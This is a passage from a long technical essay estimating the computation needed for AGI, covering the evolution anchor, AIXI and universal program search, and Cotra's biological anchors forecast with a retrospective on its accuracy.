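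Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate the total saving and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure to 1e36 FLOP. A saving of 10 would reduce it to 1e31, only ten times the most optimistic projection for 2030, and a saving of 25 would reduce it to 1e16, which an H100 performs in ten seconds. This range is too wide to show whether the route is feasible.

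### Was Earth lucky?

A rerun might also fail. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produced intelligent beings, those beings would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, because planets where it failed have no observers. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If intelligence is that rare, a simulation would have to cover an enormous number of planets. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil suggests dividing the estimated computation by the probability of success. Since that probability could be almost anything, he worries that the estimate may be worthless.

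Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there would be vastly more observers, so this assumption strongly favours that hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under the main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. Intelligence evolved on every observer's planet, so the fact that it evolved on ours is not by itself evidence of how easily it evolves.

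Shulman and Bostrom's partial answer is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. The selection effect guarantees that people will find every necessary step in their own ancestry, but not that they will find the same abilities in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants, which split from the human line about 300 and 100 million years ago, are intelligent too. Evolving a clever animal from one with a primitive nervous system therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

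This leaves two places where luck could have played a part. The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and it may have had some rare feature that made later brains possible. The step from clever animal to human also happened only once. That is weak evidence that the step was difficult, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following.

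The timing of evolution on Earth also suggests a limit on how many improbable steps it involved. Suppose evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the few planets that passed them all in time, the steps would tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar interval between the last step and the end of the habitable period. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, which suggests fewer than eight hard steps. At most one of them is likely to have fallen in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

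If there are *N* hard steps, the chance of passing them all in time *T* grows roughly as *Tᴺ*. Erdil used this to estimate how much longer a simulation would have to run. He assumed about ten hard steps and one success per 1e20 planets, both from a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Raising the odds by a factor of 1e20 then takes (1e20)^(1/10) = 100 times as long, which increases Cotra's total to 1e43 FLOP. With only two steps, the factor would be 1e10. The model is open to dispute, and *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) reports research suggesting that the supposedly hard steps may not have been improbable.

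### Twenty years away, or 18,000

Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP is 14.3 orders of magnitude more than the largest known training run used. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has so far, the gap would close in about 20 years. In 2022, Epoch AI noted that the training run for Google's language model PaLM was 17 orders of magnitude short.

But the run would need an impossible amount of energy. An H100 uses about 700 watts to perform 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1.4e12 FLOP per joule:

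1e41 FLOP ÷ 1.4e12 FLOP per joule ≈ 7e28 joules

7e28 joules ÷ 4e24 joules of sunlight per year ≈ 18,000 years

The run would use as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in 18,000 years, assuming the chips run at full speed and need no cooling. With the power per chip that Meta needed for Llama 3.1, and 40% utilisation, it would use about 100,000 years' worth.

Better chips could greatly reduce the energy needed, but probably not enough. If engineers reached the Landauer limit with circuits that still erased 500 bits per operation, as today's do for an 8-bit multiplication, the run would need about 1.5e23 joules. That is two weeks of all Earth's sunlight, or 800,000 times what a 6-gigawatt data centre uses in a year. Reducing the energy further would require circuits that erase far fewer bits.

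The same comparison for the other estimates shows how little the growth formula reveals at this scale:

| Estimate | FLOP | Years to close the gap at 5× a year | Years of Earth's sunlight at H100 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, using the brain's efficiency | 6e40 | 20 | 11,000 |
| Cotra | 1e41 | 20 | 18,000 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3e44 | 25 | 54 million |
| Erdil | 1e45 | 26 | 180 million |
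| Separate surroundings for every worm | 1e48 | 31 | 180 billion |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 1e60 | 48 | 2e23 |

If computing keeps growing on trend, even simulating every atom will be feasible in less than fifty years. An exponential trend makes almost any finite requirement look close if physical limits are ignored. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a similar objection to Cotra's whole forecast from the writer Nostalgebraist. He argued that if Moore's law continues indefinitely, there will obviously be enough computing at some point, even for something as absurd as simulating evolution.

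Time is a separate obstacle. To replay 600 million years in one year, a computer would have to finish each simulated second in less than two nanoseconds, or about three clock cycles on an H100. Adding chips could allow for more animals but wouldn't make their lives pass faster, because each moment depends on the one before. Engineers would have to shorten the simulated history as well as shrink the population.

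### An upper bound, if it is one

Cotra uses this computation to estimate an upper limit on what AGI would need, not to propose that anyone carry it out. If human engineers can design methods at least as efficient as natural selection, they should need no more computation than evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt call this a "soft upper bound", since the assumption could be wrong. Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, though she gives only 10% weight to a requirement close to that figure.

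Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends this kind of use in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that the method is valuable despite its many weaknesses. He also expected developers to reach some of Cotra's more extreme milestones this century, which he took as a strong sign that transformative AI is feasible (Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*). But 1e41 physical FLOP is very unlikely to be one of those milestones, and a limit on the computing required is little help in estimating when transformative AI will arrive if nobody can ever afford that much.

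Critics dispute the upper bound. Sempere thinks it is less convincing because it leaves out the environment, and the selection effect means that evolution's computation may usually produce nothing intelligent. A respondent to Erdil dismisses the bound because it doesn't explain why neural networks succeeded with so little computation. Erdil replies that this misses the purpose of an upper bound, and that a decade of progress from larger training runs is not strong evidence against a requirement of around 1e40 FLOP.

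Jennifer Lin makes a more basic objection in *Biological Anchors external review*. A search only works if the set of designs it covers contains a good one, and nobody knows how to specify such a set for general intelligence that a computer could search efficiently. Evolution could produce brains with complicated feedback loops and wiring that changes during life, whereas the neural networks of 2020 mostly had fixed designs. If the set left out something essential, the search would use 1e41 FLOP on designs that could never work.

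Cotra puts the chance that more computation would be necessary at 10%. She considers 25% defensible but does not see how anyone could justify 50%. Her main reason for thinking it unlikely is that neural networks have learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used to produce those abilities.

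## AIXI and searching all possible programs

Searching all possible programs avoids Lin's objection to rerunning evolution, since any program that is an AGI must be among them. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length, so this proposal needs more computing than any other.

The best-known approach based on searching all possible programs is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines a rule for choosing actions with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1964.

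### Weighing every program

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A short program could print "01" forever, and a longer one could print these ten digits and then nothing but zeros. Solomonoff induction keeps every program whose output begins with the data. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, ℓ(p), and adds up the weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

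The probability that the next digit is 0 is then M(x0) / M(x). A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Simple explanations therefore dominate the prediction, but a complicated one can still do so if all the simpler ones are inconsistent with the data.

Solomonoff induction needs very little data. If a program of *N* bits generates the sequence, it makes fewer than *N* mistakes before its predictions become perfect, as Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Universal Predictors*. It predicts whichever digit is backed by programs with more total weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. After *N* mistakes, at most 2^(−N) would be left, which is the weight of the correct program alone.

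AIXI extends this to an agent that acts. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the whole definition in one line:

action at step *t* = arg max_aₜ Σ_oₜrₜ … max_aₜ₊ₘ Σ_oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program *q* that reproduces all the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions, and then produces one particular future. The total weight of these programs measures how likely that future is. The square brackets contain the reward the agent would collect in that future, up to *m* steps ahead. The alternating sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima select the agent's best action at every later step.

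According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that badly chosen weights can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

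### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI's formula sums over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing the next digit. No algorithm can decide which ones do, so AIXI is uncomputable.

A computer could still approximate AIXI by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that the chosen action would eventually settle on the right one, but nobody could tell when that had happened, and the process would take far too long to be useful.

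He therefore designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Before acting, it goes through all possible mathematical proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that provably never overstate the reward they can earn. It then runs all of these programs each time it needs to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Each choice takes about *t* × 2^*l* computing steps.

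The preparation takes even more computing. Checking all proofs of up to *k* bits takes about *k*² × 2^*k* steps, and Hutter expects a proof about a program to be much longer than the program itself. AIXItl also cannot use good programs that have no short proof. But if some program within its limits outperforms people and can justify its actions in the required way, AIXItl will perform at least as well, though it will be slower by a constant factor that Hutter calls "unfortunately very large".

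### Levin search and the fastest algorithm

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, is simpler. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computer's time, where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, and stops when one of them produces a correct answer. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time, so if it is the one that finds the answer, the search takes about a million times as long as running it alone.

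That factor, 2^*l*, depends on the length of the best program and not on the size of the problem, so it is constant for a given type of problem. Levin search is therefore not intractable in the usual sense. But the constant can be enormous, and there is no quick way to check whether a program is an AGI.

Hutter found a way to remove the multiplying factor. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a method that spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the case at hand, and the remaining 80% running the program that currently has the lowest limit. Its running time is at most:

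5 × (proven time limit of the best program) + *d* × (time to calculate that limit) + *c*

For example, the standard method for multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ steps. If a much faster method exists, along with a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm will find it and take about five times as long as that method, provided *n* is large enough.

The drawback is the size of the constants. The fixed overhead *c* is roughly 40 × 2^(k+1) × *k*² steps, where *k* is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, *c* is about 1e309 steps, enough for the standard method to multiply matrices with more than 1e102 rows.

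### What 2.3 bits a year can buy

Trying every program of *l* bits takes at least 2^*l* steps, so each doubling of computation adds one bit to the program length that can be searched. Fivefold annual growth adds 2.3 bits a year, as calculated earlier. The table shows the longest programs that could be searched with various amounts of computing.

| Computing available | Longest programs, at 1 FLOP each | Longest programs, at 1e9 FLOP each |
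|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run (5e26 FLOP) | 88 bits | 58 bits |
| Projected largest run in 2030 (2e29 FLOP) | 97 bits | 67 bits |
| One year at the heat limit of present chips (2e38 FLOP) | 127 bits | 97 bits |

A program of 1,000 bits is as long as 125 characters of text. There are 2^1000, or about 1e301, programs of this length. Even at one FLOP each, trying them all would take 274 orders of magnitude more computation than training Grok 4. If computing grew fivefold every year without limit, the gap would close in 392 years.

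Computing power can't keep growing for that long, because on the same trend it would reach the heat limit for present chips in about 17 years. Even much better hardware would hardly help. A computer running at the Landauer limit on all the sunlight that reaches Earth could erase about 1.3e45 bits a year. If testing a program took only one erasure, a year's search would cover programs of up to about 150 bits, and each additional bit would double the length of the search.

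Nobody knows how long the shortest AGI program is. The code for training even a basic language model usually runs to thousands of characters, and the trained model is far larger. Llama 3's parameters take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16-bit precision. The uncertainty alone makes any estimate of the computing needed meaningless, since an error of 100 bits in the program's length changes the estimate by 30 orders of magnitude.

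The exponent can shrink, however, if the search learns from experience. This idea goes back to Solomonoff, and Achille and Soatto (2026) develop it in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. A solver that has seen related problems can describe new solutions in fewer bits, for instance by reusing parts of old ones. If experience shortened a solution's description from 1,000 bits to 60, the search would be 2^940 times as fast. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible speed-up, measured in bits, equals the information that the training data share with the solution.

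Their result applies to tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proving theorems or writing code that must pass tests. The speed-up from the data, measured in bits, can't exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the process that produced the data. The result gives the largest possible speed-up, but not how much computation it takes to learn enough from the data to achieve it.

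### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI by replacing the two parts that require the most computing. Their agent considers a family of simple models instead of all possible programs. These models predict the next bit from the most recent 32 to 96 bits of experience. A method called context tree weighting combines all of them efficiently and, like AIXI, gives simpler ones more weight. The agent plans with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had recently made Go programs much stronger.

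In AIXItl, each extra bit of program length doubles the computation. With these changes, the computation for each simulated future grows only in proportion to the length of the memory and the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games without telling it the rules. In the "tiger" game, for example, it had to open one of two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other, and could pay to listen for the tiger first. Kuhn poker is a simplified poker game with three cards. On an ordinary workstation with eight processor cores, the agent came close to the best possible play in all eight of the smaller games:

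| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per step | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
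| Kuhn poker | 5 million | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The scores can't be compared between games because each game has its own rewards. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.06, per round.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. With four actions and 65,536 possible observations at each step, there are about 5e21 ways the next four steps could go. The agent simulated 500 of them before each move. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill made them harmless.

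This was a success for a general method, but the agent gave up much of AIXI's generality. It needed half a million steps to master tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. It can do well only where recent experience is enough to predict what comes next, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. Planning also contributed little in most of the games. When they replaced the tree search with a much simpler search, the score fell sharply only in extended tiger, from 3.97 to −0.97.

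More recent theory suggests that an agent could do without planning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts its own future reward for each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that the agent eventually comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour, given certain assumptions about what its predictor can represent. The agent avoids the exponential computation needed to look ahead, but in its general form it still relies on the same kind of universal prediction as AIXI.

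### Training neural networks to imitate universal prediction

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to do universal prediction. They generated random programs in a seven-instruction language that can in principle express any computation, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. With unlimited data and a large enough network that learned perfectly, the predictions would approach those of Solomonoff induction as the limits on the programs were relaxed. The computationally demanding search would happen once, during training, and each later prediction would need little computing.

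Larger networks made better predictions. The largest transformer matched the best possible predictor in a separate test on simpler data, for which that predictor is known. Transformers trained on the random programs also did somewhat better than chance on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But they did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256, and Grau-Moya and colleagues could not guarantee that any of the networks had become universal.

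The amount of training gives an idea of how far they were from that goal. Each network saw about 64 million (about 2^26) sequences. A program with a 2^(−40) chance of being sampled would appear about once in 17,000 training runs of that size. A network can predict the output of a program that rare only by generalising from others.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how large the error can get in rare cases like this. They consider a predictor whose total loss, averaged over all environments, exceeds the ideal by a small amount, η bits. Its extra prediction error, averaged in the same way, is at most about 0.7η. But in a single environment whose shortest description has *K* bits, the extra error can be as large as roughly η × 2^*K*.

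Their proof shows how a low average loss can hide many errors. Suppose a sequence has an opening that the ideal predictor expects with a probability of only 2^(−30). A flawed predictor could guess at random for a million digits after that opening, and its average loss would rise by less than a thousandth of a bit. In an environment that always begins with that opening, it would get about half of those million digits wrong. Approximation therefore doesn't remove the exponential entirely, because a predictor that needs far less computation than AIXItl may instead make errors on rare and complicated tasks.

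This may not matter much for AGI, because people don't perform well in all computable environments either. Li and Teng also show that developers can limit the penalty on the tasks they care about. If those tasks make up 1% of the training data, the penalty is at most about 100η plus a small constant, however rare the tasks would otherwise be. Text written by people, unlike random programs, already contains many examples of the tasks people want done.

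### Definition or design?

Hutter presented AIXI as a possible mathematical definition of AI and thought he had reduced the problem to "(mere) computational questions". Veness and colleagues likewise describe it as a standard for optimal behaviour and compare it to minimax, the principle behind perfect play in games such as chess. On this reading, nobody proposed building AIXI, and the computing it needs is not an estimate for AGI, just as Shannon's 10¹²⁰ variations were not an estimate for beating Kasparov. Hutter deliberately left computing time out of the definition. He points out that breaking a common kind of encryption counts as easy for AIXI because a very short program can do it, even though that program would take an impossibly long time.

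On the other reading, practical systems approximate the ideal. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, suggest that today's large sequence models may be among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff induction so far. A network that learns to predict many kinds of sequences must infer from context which process is producing the current sequence. In the ideal case, its predictions equal a weighted average of the predictions of all the processes in its training data.

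*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes this, arguing that good prediction does not show that a model weighs programs by their length. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but they look random to a method that searches only for statistical patterns. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that language models have broken a rule in tests that ideal predictors of this kind must follow, and they attribute this to differences between finite models and the ideal.

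AIXI can both define ideal intelligence and be something language models approximate, just as minimax defines perfect chess and Deep Blue approximated it. If AIXI is only a definition, AIXItl's 2^*l* factor shows at most how much computation would be enough, and that amount is far too large to be useful for planning. If language models approximate AIXI, the theory still doesn't determine how much computation a useful approximation needs. Researchers have to estimate that by measuring how quickly real networks improve as they grow. The theory does imply that average scores can hide very large errors on rare tasks.

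The literal search is infeasible on either reading. Hutter expected that removing the factor of 2^*l* without giving up universality would "almost certainly be a very difficult task". The approximations that work have all given up some universality, but an AGI probably doesn't need full universality.

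## Training a neural network the size of a brain

Training a neural network avoids AIXI's exponential search because it keeps adjusting one program instead of trying all of them. But nobody can prove in advance that training will find a good program, or say how much computation it will take. The most influential attempt to estimate that amount is Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which are amounts of computation taken from biology and used to guess what a machine would need. Evolution's 1e41 FLOP is the largest of the report's six anchors, but Cotra gives most of the weight to three others, which start from a network roughly as powerful as a human brain.

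The report estimates how much computation it would take to train a single transformative model using 2020 methods. A transformative model is one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% to 30% a year.

### The formula

Training means running the network over a large number of samples of experience and adjusting it after each one. The total is therefore a product:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

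*F* is the computation the network performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in that time. *H* is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to determine whether a change made the network better or worse. The rest of the formula, *K* × *P*^α, is the number of samples needed to train a network with *P* parameters. Cotra takes *K* to be about 1,700 and α about 0.8, based on machine-learning theory and experiments. A network ten times as large then needs 6.3 times as many samples. Each sample also takes ten times as much computation, so the total rises 63-fold.

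For *F*, she starts from 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain, close to Carlsmith's median, and multiplies by ten because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. That gives 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

A typical neural network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. To keep up with human speech or reaction times, it would have to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. A network that performs 1e16 FLOP per second would therefore have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra centres her estimate on 3e14, which is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 700 times as many parameters as Llama 3 has.

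Suppose the learner needs about nine hours of experience, or 32,000 subjective seconds, to judge a change. The calculation is then:

samples = 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14

FLOP per sample = 1e16 × 32,000 = 3.2e20

total = 6.5e14 × 3.2e20 ≈ 2e35 FLOP

Cotra used probability distributions for the inputs rather than single values, and her median for this case is 3e34, about a seventh as much. With the single values, the network would go through 660 billion years of experience, so developers would have to run enormous numbers of copies in parallel, each much faster than real time. The formula doesn't cover where that experience would come from.

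The later rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives an independent check on Cotra's short-horizon estimate. A model with 3e14 parameters would need 6e15 tokens and 1.1e31 FLOP to train, which is close to Cotra's median of about 1e31. The agreement doesn't show whether a model of that size would be transformative, and 6e15 tokens is twelve times the text on the indexed web.

### Horizon length

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each token. A model doing customer service might get it at the end of a call, after a few minutes. A model that has to learn new skills as quickly as people do may need much longer horizons, because nobody can tell which of two learners is better until both have spent some time learning.

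Cotra's argument for long horizons started from how inefficiently neural networks learn. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, read the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Gradient descent, the standard training method, had not become much more efficient in decades. Cotra therefore expected developers to turn to meta-learning, which would use gradient descent to train a model that has its own, better way of learning. The human ability to learn probably evolved through selection over whole generations, so her default guess for the horizon was months or years.

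She tested the idea on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. That would explain why nobody had done it. But 2e25 FLOP is only 4% of what Grok 4's training used, so by this estimate the cost is no longer an obstacle.

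Several methods could shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, much as parents reward a child for doing homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it chain them together, or train it on short tasks and hope the skill transfers to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota was trained with a horizon of about two minutes but learned to win 20-minute games, largely because its fast combat play made up for mediocre strategy.

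A few long tasks can still dominate the total. If 1% of the samples need a year of experience each, the average horizon is at least 0.01 × 3.2e7 seconds, or almost four days, even if the rest take a second. Cotra also tried a model in which a share *q* of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2, and nobody knew which value was closer to the truth.

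### The anchors and their weights

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. Cotra multiplies the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds, the 32 years she allows a person to reach peak productivity, and gets 1e24 FLOP. Machines in 2020 learned far less efficiently. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge, such as a sense of what faces look like. Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with natural ones suggested that human products typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a factor of 1,000, which gives a median of 1e27 FLOP.

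She then adjusted for the fact that nobody had built such a model. AlphaStar's training used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and companies would have spent far more if they had expected to get a transformative model. She therefore ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27, with larger reductions for lower requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved its median to 1e28. It also removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of the others.

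The genome anchor assumes a network with the brain's speed but far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution searched through genomes, not every possible wiring of the brain. If training had to find only that much information over long horizons, it would need far fewer samples. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that could be generated from so few parameters. If they could, the video-game learner would have cost only a few million dollars, and somebody would probably have trained one. She found the anchor more useful as a guess at how much of the training must involve long horizons.

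| Anchor | Assumption | Median, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A child's learning, times 1,000, adjusted upwards | 1e28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, 7.5e8 parameters, 1 to 32 years | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
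| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report gives slightly different medians and reverses the weights of the short and long horizons. In both versions, the middle of the combined distribution falls within the medium horizon.

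Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She considered the long horizon a "naive" default that tends to overestimate the computing needed, and thought there was an 80% chance that it or something that needs less computing would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected the methods for shortening horizons to reduce them from months to hours or days, but probably not to seconds.

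### From a requirement to a year

The other half of the forecast estimates when somebody could afford the training. Epoch AI summarises its assumptions:

- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, but never exceeds 1% of the largest economy's output.

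The spending limit is based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), Cotra derived the growth rate from the assumptions that a company would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and that an AI project would be willing to spend about $100 billion on one by 2040. Spending would have to double roughly every two years to grow that much.

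These assumptions make it possible to follow the medium-horizon anchor to a date. A dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, which becomes 4e17 in 2025 and 1e20 in 2045. If the American economy grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of its output in 2045 is about $440 billion. Spending would have reached the limit a few years earlier. The largest affordable run in 2045 would then be:

4.4e11 dollars × 1e20 FLOP per dollar ≈ 4e31 FLOP

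Cotra limited the gain from algorithms for this anchor to a factor of 1,000, which lowers the requirement from 3e34 to 3e31 FLOP. Affordable computing would therefore reach the requirement around 2045. Her full calculation, with all the anchors and their distributions, gives a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. It puts the probability of enough affordable computing at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

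### What the forecast got right and wrong

The forecast was close for the largest training run of 2025. A budget of $1 billion at 4e17 FLOP per dollar buys 4e26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5e26. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, Grok 4's training would have cost roughly $700 million.

Cotra's forecast for algorithms was much less accurate than the one for physical computing. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review reports that Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but later measurements found that it tripled each year. Because of both errors, the forecast assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the measured growth was 10.7-fold.

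AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP is 11.5 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon requirement. By a rough calculation that ignores all limits on spending and algorithms, growth of 3.6-fold a year from 2020 would close that gap in 21 years, and 10.7-fold growth would close it in 11, around 2031. Correcting only the rate for algorithms gives about 12.5 years, so that one error explains most of the difference. Even 3.6-fold is too high for the forecast's later years, because its assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms multiply to only about 2.6-fold a year from 2025 on for the medium horizon.

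Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet's original score on ImageNet. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. On average, the computation required halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by 68% a year.

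Cotra then lowered this rate. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving ImageNet scores, but not on improving a transformative model that did not exist yet. Progress might also have to happen separately in language, vision and movement. She acknowledged that her estimate rested on little work, writing that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

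Halving the computing requirement every two years reduces it 32-fold over ten years, and halving it every 16 months reduces it about 180-fold. Tripling efficiency every year reduces it 59,000-fold. So even without Cotra's adjustment, a forecast based on the study would have seriously underestimated the reduction.

Hernandez and Brown's 2020 result may well be correct for the task they measured, matching a 2012 classifier, but that task was a poor guide to the largest training runs. It needs little computation, and many later inventions help mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, and Patel and Han's small runs improved only 1.57-fold a year, close to the 2020 result. It is uncertain whether the faster rate applies to abilities that no model has yet.

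Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress also looks too low. For the medium horizon, she allowed a thousandfold gain by 2100. At a threefold gain each year, efficiency would have passed that limit in 2026.

Horizon length is harder to check. Astral Codex Ten compares it with how long people take to do the tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. By early 2026, models could complete tasks that take people hours, and the length of those tasks was approaching a full day. Since that had not produced AGI, the review treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out. It also argues that AGI probably doesn't need horizons of years, because few human projects take that long and most can be divided into shorter parts.

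However, METR measures the length of tasks that a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback a model gets during training. Language models learned most of what they know by predicting one token at a time, with a horizon of about a second. They can now often complete a day's work in software, which suggests that short-horizon training carries over to long tasks better than Cotra's default assumed. But much of the improvement came from later training on longer tasks, so it only partly supports the short-horizon anchor. Total computation is a better test, and no training run has yet clearly reached the equivalent of 1e31 FLOP with 2020 methods.

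### Objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the whole method, arguing that facts about biology don't reveal how much computation a different process would need. Astral Codex Ten's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), summarizes his argument by contrasting scientists working in laboratories with nematodes eating one another. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from new ideas that would make the old calculations irrelevant. He also pointed to the method's record, and predicted that when AGI was only two years away, someone would still be publishing a biological estimate that put it 30 years away.

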